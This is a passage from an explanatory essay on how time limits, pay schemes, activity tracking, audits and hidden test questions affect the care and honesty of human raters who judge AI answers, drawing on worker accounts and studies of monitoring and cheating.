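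Even this gain is uncertain. Some students made dozens of mistakes and others made none, so the gap between the two averages is slightly smaller than its standard error. The working paper reports a highly significant effect, but it used a Poisson regression, which assumes far less variation between students than there was. The harsh penalty may well have worked, but 61 students are too few to be confident that it did.

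The evidence for an effect on punctuality is stronger. Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return late than unmonitored students, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

Students facing the mild penalty returned late even though they worked no longer and no more accurately than unmonitored students. The multitask model therefore does not explain their lateness, which it would attribute to taking more care over the coins. Belot and Schröder conclude that the students resented being distrusted and retaliated in the way that had the mildest consequences for them. Returning late carried no fine and little shame, while theft is a crime. Monitored students also had to make a second trip to collect part of their pay, which may have annoyed them for reasons unrelated to trust.

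Theft did not change, but only nine people stole anything, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Those nine mostly took rare coins, such as a 50-cent piece from the Vatican that sold for €3 on eBay.

If raters behave like these students, the unmeasured parts of their job could suffer in two ways. Raters can take less care because care takes time and speed is rewarded, and annoyed raters can neglect whatever nobody checks. On most projects that might include reporting a confusing instruction, flagging a broken prompt or writing a comment that an engineer could use. Rewarding speed less would ease the time pressure but do little about resentment. However, the evidence for resentment comes from students working with coins, while raters themselves have said a good deal about time pressure.

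### Five minutes a task

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, supplies raters for Google's AI products, including its chatbot Gemini. It employed about 1,400 of them in May 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). They grade and rewrite answers from Google's models, and many have a master's degree or a doctorate.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes several raters' accounts of their working day. A woman who worked on Google projects through Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, said she checked facts all day with five minutes for each task and "a strict handling time, which they closely monitor". Another Digitive worker called the estimated time "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs, because nobody knew how their times compared with everyone else's.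 A third recalled that the head of rating projects for Google had warned workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said that managers discouraged raters from spending an hour researching something they did not know, and told them to ask Gemini, finish in five minutes and move on. A rater who did this with the rice question would be using one of Google's models to check another. If Gemini also gave two weeks as the time cooked rice keeps, the rater would approve the mistake.

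Workers on other projects describe similar limits. A rater at Telus, another supplier, had five paid minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though a video could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for only five. A former Outlier worker described essay-length tasks on projects with an average of five minutes a task. On some Outlier projects with a one-hour maximum, a task that ran over expired, and the worker lost the whole hour's pay. In *I’m paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results*, Allen (2024) describes having a few minutes to label each result, "less time than it takes to do the job right". Allen is secretary of the Alphabet Workers Union, which campaigns on these conditions. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that raters at the contractors Appen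 and Accenture sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot.

Such limits worry raters because reading the answers can leave no time to check any of their claims. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed for adults, two 600-word answers take five minutes to read once.

Google's public replies are about who employs the raters. Google told Fraizer that they work for Hitachi and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that in September 2025, after a round of layoffs, a Google spokesperson said much the same about GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, and added that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer and had not yet commented when Goreja's article appeared. Google did not mention task timers in either reply.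 Allen writes that Google "assigns our time limits". If that is also true of the GlobalLogic projects, who employs the raters matters much less, because the customer sets the limits.

GlobalLogic measures accuracy as well as speed. Fraizer reports that it expects its content moderators to be 97% accurate. In the multitask model, a reward for accuracy can offset a reward for speed, provided the checker can recognise an accurate judgment. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the written guidance behind the 97% target did not cover the range of AI answers raters had to judge. A rater in that position can meet the time limit by working faster but has no reliable way to meet the accuracy target.

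### How common are limits that are too short?

The best available figures come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. If everyone answered the question, about 110 people had to meet time estimates, and at least 56 of them often found the estimates too short.

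More than 60% of respondents said they had, at least occasionally, skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. This may be the most useful number in the survey because it describes what workers did rather than how they felt. Skipping can be the honest choice for a rater who cannot do a task properly in the time. But it also means that raters keep passing on the tasks that need the most time until someone is willing to rush them.

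The sample has serious limits. The union tested the questions on its own members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey like that, and the union was trying to organise many of the same workers. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, so the complaint extends well beyond one employer, but 160 volunteers are not enough to show what share of all raters would agree. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers whether they had enough time to be accurate but did not measure the accuracy of their ratings.

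### A score for moving the mouse

Activity scores can distort the work in a different way. In *digital boss*, Brad Salomons (2026) describes his own experience with one. He had retired early from a government job and joined an AI training platform in late 2025, where he matched images and wrote long descriptions that could serve as prompts for an image generator. The platform required him to run software that tracked his time and gave him a productivity score.

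He accepted the time tracking, agreeing that some people would otherwise lie about their hours, but he objected to the score. He said the software treated mouse movement as work, so a few seconds of stillness lowered his score. A score below 65% risked putting him on a list of people with restricted access to tasks.

He got into the habit of sliding the mouse around the desk while he read and nudging it after every sentence he typed. He also stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video, because he knew they would lower his score however well he did them.

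The needless mouse movement was clearly gaming, since it raised the score without improving the work, but it probably did little harm beyond the distraction. Avoiding the reading tasks could do more damage, because it changes who does them. If other raters reacted as Salomons did, long passages would tend to go to people who did not mind a poor score or had a better way of faking a good one. Checking the quality of his own ratings would not reveal this, and they might even improve as he dropped the harder work.

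The platform also timed Salomons's tasks and gave them to someone else when he took too long. He considers himself quick with a computer but says he had to rush. He compares the timer with a supervisor from an earlier shop job, who could tell efficient people from those who only looked efficient.

This is one man's account, and he does not name the platform or explain how he learned what the score measured. He may have misjudged its formula, but a rater who believes that staying still will lose him work will behave as this man did even if the belief is wrong. A platform that keeps its formula secret cannot easily correct that belief.

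Some workers have won protection from this kind of scoring. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google Help contractors at Accenture negotiated a contract in 2024 that bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movement.

### Do people need the extra time?

A short time limit would do little harm if people judged just as well in less time, and for some tasks they do. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 online workers to identify dog breeds in 250 photographs. Three groups saw each photograph for a tenth of a second, one second or two and a half seconds, then took as long as they needed to answer. After Lim and colleagues counted two terrier breeds that many people confused as one, average accuracy was 88% at a tenth of a second, 98% at one second and 96% at two and a half. They suggest that the group with the longest viewing time may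 have grown bored, since nobody could answer until the photograph vanished.

The shortest time limit reduced accuracy most on hard pictures. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy was 69% with a limit of a tenth of a second and 95% with a limit of one second. When at least two of three workers agreed, their shared answer was almost always right, even in the fastest group. But workers in that group agreed on only about 161 of the 250 photographs, compared with 212 in the one-second group, so the company would have had to send many more pictures back for another look.

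Time limits have improved judgments of text too. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search, and hid each document after a set time. Maddalena (2017) reports in *Crowdsourcing Relevance* that the limits unexpectedly improved the quality of the results across four experiments. Lim and colleagues also cite research by Walczyk and colleagues in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure.

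A sensible time limit can evidently keep people focused on a task. But none of these experiments limited the time for long comparisons that require checking facts. A reader can often tell at a glance whether a document is about the right subject, but has to leave the page to find out whether rice keeps for two weeks. Lim and colleagues warn that their limits, which last only a few seconds, might not suit long documents. They also say that a task should not expire without payment after someone has worked on it, which is what the former Outlier worker said happened.

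### Are unusually fast answers worse?

Researchers have also compared fast and slow answers from people who set their own pace. These comparisons are harder to interpret because difficult items take longer and produce more mistakes. Lim and colleagues examined an older collection of picture labels from over 2,500 people who had no time limit. They found that 2,425 people spent longer on average on the pictures they got wrong, while only 118 showed the opposite pattern. This does not mean that hurrying would have made them more accurate.

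Lim and colleagues conclude that a company loses little by cutting the time people spend on pictures they would get wrong anyway. That is reasonable for a blurred photograph, since staring at it rarely makes it clearer, but much less convincing for an AI answer, because a rater can use extra minutes to find evidence.

*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) confirms an earlier finding that workers who finish too quickly or too slowly are typically less accurate, and adds that the relationship varies by task. Within the normal range, speed is a weak guide to quality. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), which covers 674 workers answering questions about videos, those who took longer noticed slightly more of what was in the videos (a correlation of 0.23 between time and recall), but their labels were hardly more likely to be right (a correlation of 0.04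 between time and precision).

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed the same three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, for weeks as they labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. The typical gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine. Inter-rater agreement also fell, from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

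The timing suggests that faster labelling did not cause the drop in agreement. The three labellers sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off. They were also about as quick on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that long runs of the same label were a better warning sign. These runs became more common as agreement fell, especially for two of the three labellers. A timer would not have caught this, since a bored rater can choose "neutral" repeatedly at a normal speed. However, agreement is an imperfect stand-in for accuracy, and three students are a very small sample.

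There is even less evidence from preference comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests whether response time indicates how strongly a rater prefers an answer, since a quick choice could mean that one answer was obviously better. In one preference dataset, response time was a weak guide. One possible explanation is that habitually fast raters give poor judgments, so a careless click looks like a strong opinion. Agreement between raters was a better guide to the strength of a preference.

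*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses mouse tracking to record which parts of a prompt and its two answers raters read. Raters who read less of an answer did not disagree with one another more. They may have skipped only what was safe to skip, or several of them may have missed the same mistake. The tracking also suggests that raters tend to reread the answer they have chosen instead of checking the other one for mistakes. Recording where someone reads is far more informative than scoring how much the mouse moves, but raters who knew a platform was scoring their reading could learn to fake that too.

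On this evidence, an implausibly quick answer is a good reason to audit the work, but not to cut the rater's pay automatically. An unusually slow answer is more likely to mean that the task was hard than that the rater was idle.

### What it costs a rater to be careful

Being paid per comparison can push raters to work fast even if no one times them. Suppose a platform pays $2 per comparison, and a rater who spends t minutes on one has a 0.5·e^(−t/5) chance of getting it wrong. The error rate is then 50% for an instant answer, 34% after two minutes, 18% after five and 7% after ten.

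If nobody checks the work, a rater earns $60 an hour at two minutes a task, $24 at five and $12 at ten. Working carefully for ten minutes a task instead of two therefore cuts the rater's hourly income by four-fifths.

Now suppose the platform audits some tasks and fines the rater for each error it finds. Let P be the share of tasks it audits multiplied by the fine. The rater's average hourly pay is then

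(60/t) × (2 − P × chance of error).

| Minutes per task | Chance of error | No audits | P = $4 | P = $6 | P = $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | **$60.00** | **$19.78** | −$0.33 | −$20.44 |
| 5 | 18% | $24.00 | $15.17 | **$10.76** | $6.34 |
| 10 | 7% | $12.00 | $10.38 | $9.56 | **$8.75** |

The bold figure in each column marks the best-paid choice. When P is $4, rushing through the task in two minutes still pays best. At $6, five minutes pays best, and at $8, ten minutes does. If the platform audits one task in ten, those values of P correspond to fines of $40, $60 and $80 on a task worth $2. A platform would struggle to collect such fines, but losing access to a project could cost a rater just as much. The $40 fine would also cause resentment without making rushing less profitable than careful work, much like the mild penalty in the coin experiment.

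Large penalties also fall on careful people. Someone who spends ten minutes on every task will still make mistakes, and would pay an $80 fine about once every 25 hours of work. The example also assumes that auditors always recognise an error and never mark a correct answer wrong. On a hard comparison, they may make either mistake.

The rater who takes ten minutes on each task now earns $8.75 an hour, which few skilled people would accept. Raising the pay per task without raising the fine would encourage rushing. At $3.87 a task and the same $80 fine, a rater would earn about $20 an hour by spending ten minutes on each task and about $36 by spending two, because rushing lets the rater collect the higher pay five times as often. To pay $20 an hour and keep ten minutes the best choice, with the same ratio of pay to fine, the platform would have to pay $4.57 a task and fine each error about $183.

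A rater paid $20 an hour, with no timer and no audits, earns the same at any speed. Taking care earns nothing extra but no longer lowers the rater's pay, so even a little pride in the work can be enough to make the rater careful. A small penalty then has a large effect. With one task in ten audited and a fine of only $10, average pay would be $9.95 an hour at two minutes a task, $17.79 at five and $19.59 at ten.

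The drawback of hourly pay is that the rater has no reason to stop at ten minutes. Even at ten, each comparison costs the company $3.33 instead of $2, and some people would take twenty. A company that pays by the hour therefore has a reason to want a timer. GlobalLogic pays its raters by the hour, between $16 and $30 according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*.

But a strict timer can bring back the problem that hourly pay had solved. If the company pays for no more than five minutes a task, as the Telus worker described, a rater on $20 an hour who takes ten minutes earns only $10 an hour. A rater who stops at five minutes earns the full $20, but in this example the error rate rises from 7% to 18%.

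The company could instead control its costs by limiting a rater's average time per task over a week. A rater who spent two minutes on each of 80 easy comparisons and fifteen on each of 20 hard ones would average 4.6 minutes, which is under a five-minute average limit. A five-minute limit on every task would cut that rater off before they finished any of the 20 hard ones.

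## Does being watched make workers more honest?

A rater who is paid for five minutes on a comparison that takes ten can rush it, lose pay, or cheat by pasting both answers into a chatbot and submitting its choice. Another form of cheating is letting someone else do the work through a bought or rented account. Platforms cite fraud as one of their main reasons for recording what raters do.

Monitoring reduces cheating when it is likely to catch the cheat and being caught has consequences. But it can also make people feel less obliged to behave well, and Siegel and colleagues found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers. None of the main experiments on honesty involved AI raters. The closest one used 3,907 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform where Herz and Zihlmann recruited their lacrosse labellers.

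### When cheats expect to get caught

Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor tested deterrence in a real workplace in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, they studied 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people for donations to a non-profit. Callers earned bonuses for exceeding their pledge targets, so they could gain by inventing pledges. Managers phoned a fraction of the donors to check, and each week the company deducted the pledges it could not confirm.

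During the experiment, the company told callers about fewer of these "bad calls", which made its checks seem rarer than they were. A significant fraction of callers responded by cheating more, but many others did not change. Nagin and colleagues found that the callers who cheated more tended to be those who thought the company treated its staff unfairly. Because callers already knew that the company checked pledges, the experiment mostly measured their fear of getting caught rather than their reaction to new surveillance.

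Monitoring software also reduced theft in restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 US restaurants that installed a program called Restaurant Guard. A waiter can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and cancelling the sale on the till. The program searched the restaurants' existing electronic records of every order for thefts too blatant to explain away, then sent managers a weekly report. The supplier's installation team set the order in which restaurants received the program, apparently without regard to how much theft each had, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that had it with others still waiting for it.

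Theft that the program could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The effect grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, more than 120 times the fall in identified theft. The program may have stopped much theft that it could not identify, or waiters may have sold more. Pierce and colleagues favour the second explanation, because waiters earned much of their income from tips and could replace the money they had been stealing by selling more drinks and giving better service. Average tips also rose, from 14.8% of the bill to about 15.1%.

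Most of the improvement came from the same waiters behaving differently. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report to managers, so they probably left by choice. In the working paper, Pierce, Snow and McAfee concluded that misconduct is primarily the result of management policy. In the published version (2015), they say more cautiously that it is not solely a matter of individual ethics.

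The telemarketing company cared about pledges and the restaurants cared about sales, and both could check them. The waiters also had an honest way to recover their lost income. A rater whose time limit is too short has no such option, because giving up the chatbot means either rushing or working unpaid.

### How monitoring can weaken honesty

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, found that surveillance increased cheating. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. But employers may monitor people more closely where misconduct is already common, so Thiel and colleagues also ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they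 would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The employees who believed they were being monitored were more likely to cheat.

Thiel and colleagues think the cause is that monitored workers feel less responsible for what they do. People usually refrain from cheating partly because they fear punishment and partly because they would blame themselves. Thiel told Brink News that workers under frequent monitoring stop feeling in control of their choices. Whoever seems to control their behaviour then also seems responsible for it. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their actions. They could then cheat without feeling that they had broken their own rules. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) connects this to moral disengagement, the psychological term for the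 ways people excuse themselves from their own standards.

Fair treatment weakened the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the promised cash reward. Monitored people who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat, which is consistent with what Nagin and colleagues found among the callers. However, dividing 200 people by both surveillance and treatment leaves small groups. The evidence for the mechanism is also weaker than the evidence for the cheating, because someone who has cheated has a motive to blame the supervisor.

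In *Does Monitoring Reduce the Agent's Preference for Honesty?*, Laird and Bailey (2016) studied cheating that the monitoring did not cover. Participants had just finished another experiment, either with or without monitoring, and then did a simple task under the same condition. The task paid more for a higher score. The researchers verified the scores of half the participants and let the other half report their own, which meant they could lie without being caught.

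Laird and Bailey compared verified scores with those other participants reported for themselves, separately for monitored and unmonitored people. If the verified scores average 10 and the self-reported scores average 13, the people reporting their own scores probably added about three points on average, although nobody can tell which of them lied. Unmonitored participants tended to report honestly, while monitored ones tended to inflate their scores. Laird and Bailey suggest that people respond to trust with honesty and find it easier to justify cheating someone who distrusts them. Raters are often in a similar position, because the platform can verify their answers to a few tasks and relies on their honesty for the rest.

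### An experiment with gig workers

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, tested both monitoring and an appeal to workers' values. In May 2019 they advertised a short data-entry job on Mechanical Turk in the name of a real start-up that made software for interior designers. The job paid $1.50 and took five to ten minutes. Workers had to copy a message into the contact forms on five interior designers' websites. They could also phone the designers for a bonus of 10 cents per voicemail left and 25 cents per short market-research survey completed.

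Burbano and Chiles secretly owned all five websites and all the phone numbers. They gave each worker a message with a different telephone extension, so they could match every form and voicemail to its sender. Nobody answered the phones, so any worker who submitted survey answers had made them up.

After workers started the job, Burbano and Chiles randomly gave them one of three messages about the company. One group read that the company valued honesty, fairness and accountability, another read that it gave 5% of its profits to community and environmental causes, and a third received no statement of values. Half of each group also read that the company would review a random 5% of tasks for data quality. This produced six groups of 632 to 692 people.

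| | No statement of values | Ethics statement | Social and environmental statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Made a false bonus claim** | | | |
| No threat of monitoring | 10.7% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Threat of monitoring | 6.9% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| **Skipped at least one website** | | | |
| No threat of monitoring | 22.0% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Threat of monitoring | 19.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

On its own, the threat of monitoring cut the share of workers making false claims by 3.8 percentage points, or more than a third. The ethics statement cut it by 3.1 points and the social and environmental statement by 2 points. The evidence is strongest for the threat. The ethics statement's effect is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only after Burbano and Chiles adjust for differences between workers. The social and environmental statement's effect is just short of significant even after that adjustment.

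Together, the ethics statement and the threat brought false claims down to 7.3%. If their separate effects had simply added up, the figure would have been 3.8%. Burbano and Chiles argue that monitoring makes it harder for workers to feel that they share the company's values. The statements of values made workers more likely to say that they shared the employer's values, but only when there was no threat. Workers who read the threat were also less likely to agree that the employer trusted its workers (72.3%, compared with 78.1% of the others).

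The case that monitoring undermines appeals to values is still fairly weak. For the social and environmental statement, adding up the separate effects predicts 4.9%, and the difference between that and the actual 6.0% could easily be due to chance. Burbano and Chiles also acknowledge that the two measures may be substitutes. If a threat and an appeal to honesty persuade the same people, using both will achieve little more than using one, even if trust does not matter.

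Their results offer some support for that explanation. Burbano and Chiles used workers' characteristics to identify the third who were most likely to cheat. Among these workers, the threat reduced false claims by about 10 percentage points and each statement of values by about 8. Among the other workers, the effects were close to zero. A platform whose raters are mostly honest would therefore gain little from either measure.

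The threat of monitoring also reduced the share of workers who tried the bonus task by about 5 percentage points. Only 576 workers, about 15%, attempted it, and more than half of them made at least one false claim. Many of those who were deterred were probably planning to cheat, but Burbano and Chiles accept that the threat may also have put off honest workers. On a rating platform, projects with the strictest surveillance could therefore attract fewer raters.

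Cheating varied more with workers' records than with any of the messages they saw. Workers with an approval rating of at least 99% from earlier employers were 8 percentage points less likely to make a false claim than otherwise similar workers. People who were dishonest in one way were also more likely to be dishonest in another. More than 52% of those who skipped all five websites claimed a false bonus, compared with 2% of those who skipped none. A platform that proves a worker deliberately deceived it once therefore has good reason to audit the rest of that person's work.

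### Do these results conflict?

Monitoring may deter the cheating it can detect but make people less honest about what it can't. The findings on callers, waiters and false bonus claims all suggest that people cheat less when they expect to get caught. Monitored participants in Laird and Bailey's study lied more about scores that nobody would verify, which fits the second part of the idea. Belot and Schröder's coin experiment gives that part mixed support, because monitored students came back later but did not steal more.

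The website task in Burbano and Chiles's experiment does not fit the idea that monitoring makes people less honest wherever it cannot reach. As far as the workers knew, their employer could not see whether they had filled in forms on other companies' websites, yet those who read the threat skipped slightly fewer websites. In the full sample, the effect of the threat alone was too small to rule out chance. Burbano and Chiles found a clearer reduction after they excluded the tenth of workers who had spent the least time on the page with the messages, but that result is less reliable because the messages themselves affect how long people spend reading the page.

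The difference may come from how well people understood the limits of the monitoring. Laird and Bailey's participants could tell that nobody would verify their scores. The Mechanical Turk workers knew only that someone might review their "data quality", and few would have tried to work out during a ten-minute job what a reviewer could see. A vague threat of review can therefore affect behavior that the employer can't check, at least for a while.

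Raters have much longer to discover those limits, and many share what they learn online. The callers changed their behaviour when the company seemed to be catching fewer false pledges, so a bluff would probably stop working on raters too. In the restaurants, where the software actually exposed theft, the effect grew over the first three months.

Thiel and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others, since people who believe they are being watched should be afraid to cheat. The participants may have thought that the surveillance would miss this kind of cheating, or that nothing would happen if they were caught. Many raters could reasonably think the same about activity tracking, which shows that someone is at the computer but not who or what made the judgment.

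### How many paid online workers use chatbots?

The most careful recent measurement of chatbot use comes from people answering surveys rather than rating AI. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid 250 people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, to answer questions about drones and privacy. On a five-minute version of the survey, they flagged 8% of Prolific respondents and 83.7% of Mechanical Turk respondents as probable chatbot users.

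Both groups had met the same entry requirements, including an approval rating above 98%. A high rating had been a good sign of honesty in Burbano and Chiles's 2019 experiment, but on Mechanical Turk it no longer kept out people who used chatbots. The 83.7% may also count some operators more than once. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents, but none of the Prolific respondents, had closely related internet addresses, which can mean one person or group is running several accounts.

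Xu and Malkin told all respondents in the consent form that they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements. Most of the Mechanical Turk respondents apparently used a chatbot anyway. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected, so respondents lost nothing if the recording gave them away. There was no unrecorded group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the recording deterred anyone.

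Researchers who hire online workers also report the problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen workers use chatbots. That figure counts every researcher who noticed any chatbot use, so it does not show what share of workers used them. The survey is relevant to rating because 58 of the 100 had hired people to evaluate AI output.

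Applying the 8% or the 83.7% to raters at companies such as Outlier or GlobalLogic would be a mistake, because these raters may have a steady income to protect and many have to pass tests before they start. Using a chatbot is also not always dishonest. A GlobalLogic rater who asks Gemini because a manager said to isn't deceiving anyone, although the company that receives the rating may wrongly believe it reflects a person's own judgment.

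Judgments copied from a chatbot are a problem even when they are well written. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers showed a chatbot's suggestions to some of 410 people labelling text for a subjective task. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they moved people's labels towards the chatbot's. A company that collects ratings to find out where people disagree with a model learns little from a rater who repeats a model's opinion.

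### What recording reveals about chatbot use

Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be the most useful sign. A single copy or paste meant little, since almost a third of respondents did it at least once. They looked for people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open-ended question, or had admitted to using AI. The recording also showed one respondent pasting "Ask ChatGPT", the text of a button on the chatbot's page, and deleting it before submitting, so the words did not appear in the finished answer.

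Other records were much less useful. Suspected chatbot users clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else, 72 times compared with 69. They switched browser tabs more often, but Xu and Malkin's published figures imply that a rule based on frequent tab switching would have caught only 24 of the 46 suspected users and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 153 respondents. The rule would have been right about 80% of people, only slightly better than the 77% or so from flagging nobody.

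Fast work may be a misleading sign of chatbot use. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen chatbot use, 28 had taken unusually fast work as a sign of it. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others. That gap could be due to chance, and nearly all the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where people may have been slower for other reasons. Even so, a minimum time per task would do little to stop someone who leaves a chatbot's answer on the screen and waits.

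These methods would work even less well on preference comparisons, because a rater only has to click on A or B, while a survey respondent has to get a chatbot's words into a text box. A rater who copies both answers into a chatbot leaves a record of the copying but not of pasting anything back, and one who photographs the screen with a phone leaves no record of either. Screenshots can show a chatbot open on the same screen, but not on a second device. Asking for written reasons would make pasting visible again, although a determined rater can retype or reword the chatbot's explanation.

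The same records can also make a careful rater look dishonest. In the cooked-rice example, a good rater would copy the claim about two weeks and search for it in another tab, which a log would record as copying, tab switching and a long pause. Punishing raters for these signs would discourage them from checking facts, so platforms should treat the signs as a reason to look at the work rather than as proof of cheating.

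Preventing people from pasting did not restore honest effort either. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 Mechanical Turk respondents, and estimate that at least 27.5% of them may still have used a chatbot. Almost 14% of the responses had no keystroke data, which suggests those people had switched off or altered the recording script. And 29.4% of the responses were plainly poor, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people not to use AI and flagged none of them. Only four of 50 had been flagged without the request, so the difference may be chance, but asking takes almost no effort.

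A company can also check the ratings for judgments copied from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a score based on agreement between raters that a chatbot's answers cannot explain. Suppose the company gives a chatbot the same comparisons and looks only at those where it prefers A. Two attentive raters will sometimes both choose B on the same comparison because they noticed the same mistake. A rater who submits the chatbot's choices will always pick A, so those ratings add no information to what the chatbot provided. This method does not require screenshots or keystroke records, and it still works when raters use a chatbot on their phones. But the company needs a reasonable idea of which chatbots raters use, and the method cannot yet reliably distinguish someone who copies a chatbot from someone who uses it well.

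### Rented and borrowed accounts

Pay rates that vary by country give people a reason to trade accounts. A rater in Kenya can earn far more through a Canadian or Spanish account, and the account's owner can take a share without doing any of the work. AlgorithmWatch reporters investigated the trade by posing as account holders. One man, using a Kenyan phone number, began to open an Outlier account with the reporters' Spanish number, through a proxy that made him appear to be at home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, but a real accomplice could have supplied it.

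The man said he obtained ten such accounts a day, in a messaging group of about 1,000 people. Those numbers may be unreliable, because the trade attracts swindlers. When the reporters tried to buy an account, another seller took $100, demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. The evidence from people looking for work is more convincing. The reporters advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings. They spoke to six people in Kenya, who all said they could get around location checks with proxies. One said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him half the earnings.

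Monitoring may catch some of this trade. A man who said he managed a team of such workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He did not know how it had detected them, but was sure it was not through the proxies. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" as well as identity checks. If his story is true, those signals can expose an organised group. They would be less likely to expose one person who regularly uses a relative's account, because the account's behaviour would not change.

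A worker using a false identity may still give good ratings. The man working through the Canadian account said that good work kept an account open, because platforms suspend accounts that submit poor work. He may well be a better judge of a chemistry answer than the account's owner. But the platform does not know whose judgment it is buying, and if it notices the deception, it may throw out good ratings along with the bad. Paying the same rate for the same work in every country, and accepting qualified people wherever they live, would remove much of the reason to rent an account.

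## Can hidden test questions keep raters careful?

A platform may not know who is behind an account or whether a chatbot is helping, but it can still test the ratings by hiding comparisons whose right answer it already knows among the others. Unlike a timer or a screenshot, these golden questions show whether the rater's judgment was right.

Hidden test questions, also called golden questions, are good at exposing people who guess. There is much less evidence that they make anyone more careful, and they work least well on hard comparisons, where the platform is seldom sure of the right answer. The most relevant experiment involved only 90 raters. The results that span several years come from airport security, where computers add fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

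### From a known answer to a bonus

Suppose a platform wants one rater to judge 1,000 comparisons. It picks perhaps 50 more in which one answer is clearly better, for instance because several experts agree. It scatters these among the 1,000, unmarked and in the same layout. The platform then uses the share of the 50 that the rater got right as a sign of how carefully they judged the rest. In a simple scheme, everyone receives base pay, and anyone who reaches a pass mark also receives a bonus.

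A short test can pass many raters who guess on some of their tasks. Suppose raters must answer at least nine of ten golden questions correctly to earn a bonus. A rater who always guesses is right half the time and passes about 1% of the time. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time passes about 91% of the time, so about 9% of careful raters miss the bonus. A rater who is careful on four tasks in five and guesses on the fifth is still right 86% of the time, and passes about 58% of the time.

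A longer test does better only if the pass mark is in the right place.

| Tasks the rater judges carefully | Average accuracy | Chance of passing: 10 questions, pass mark 9 | 100 questions, pass mark 80 | 100 questions, pass mark 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Four in five | 86% | 58% | 96% | 16% |
| Nine in ten | 90.5% | 76% | Over 99% | 65% |
| All | 95% | 91% | Over 99% | 99% |

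With 100 hidden test questions and a pass mark of 80, a rater can cut effort by a fifth with only a 4% risk of losing the bonus. With a pass mark of 90, a rater who does this loses the bonus 84% of the time, while a fully careful rater still almost always passes.

### When the rater adjusts to the test

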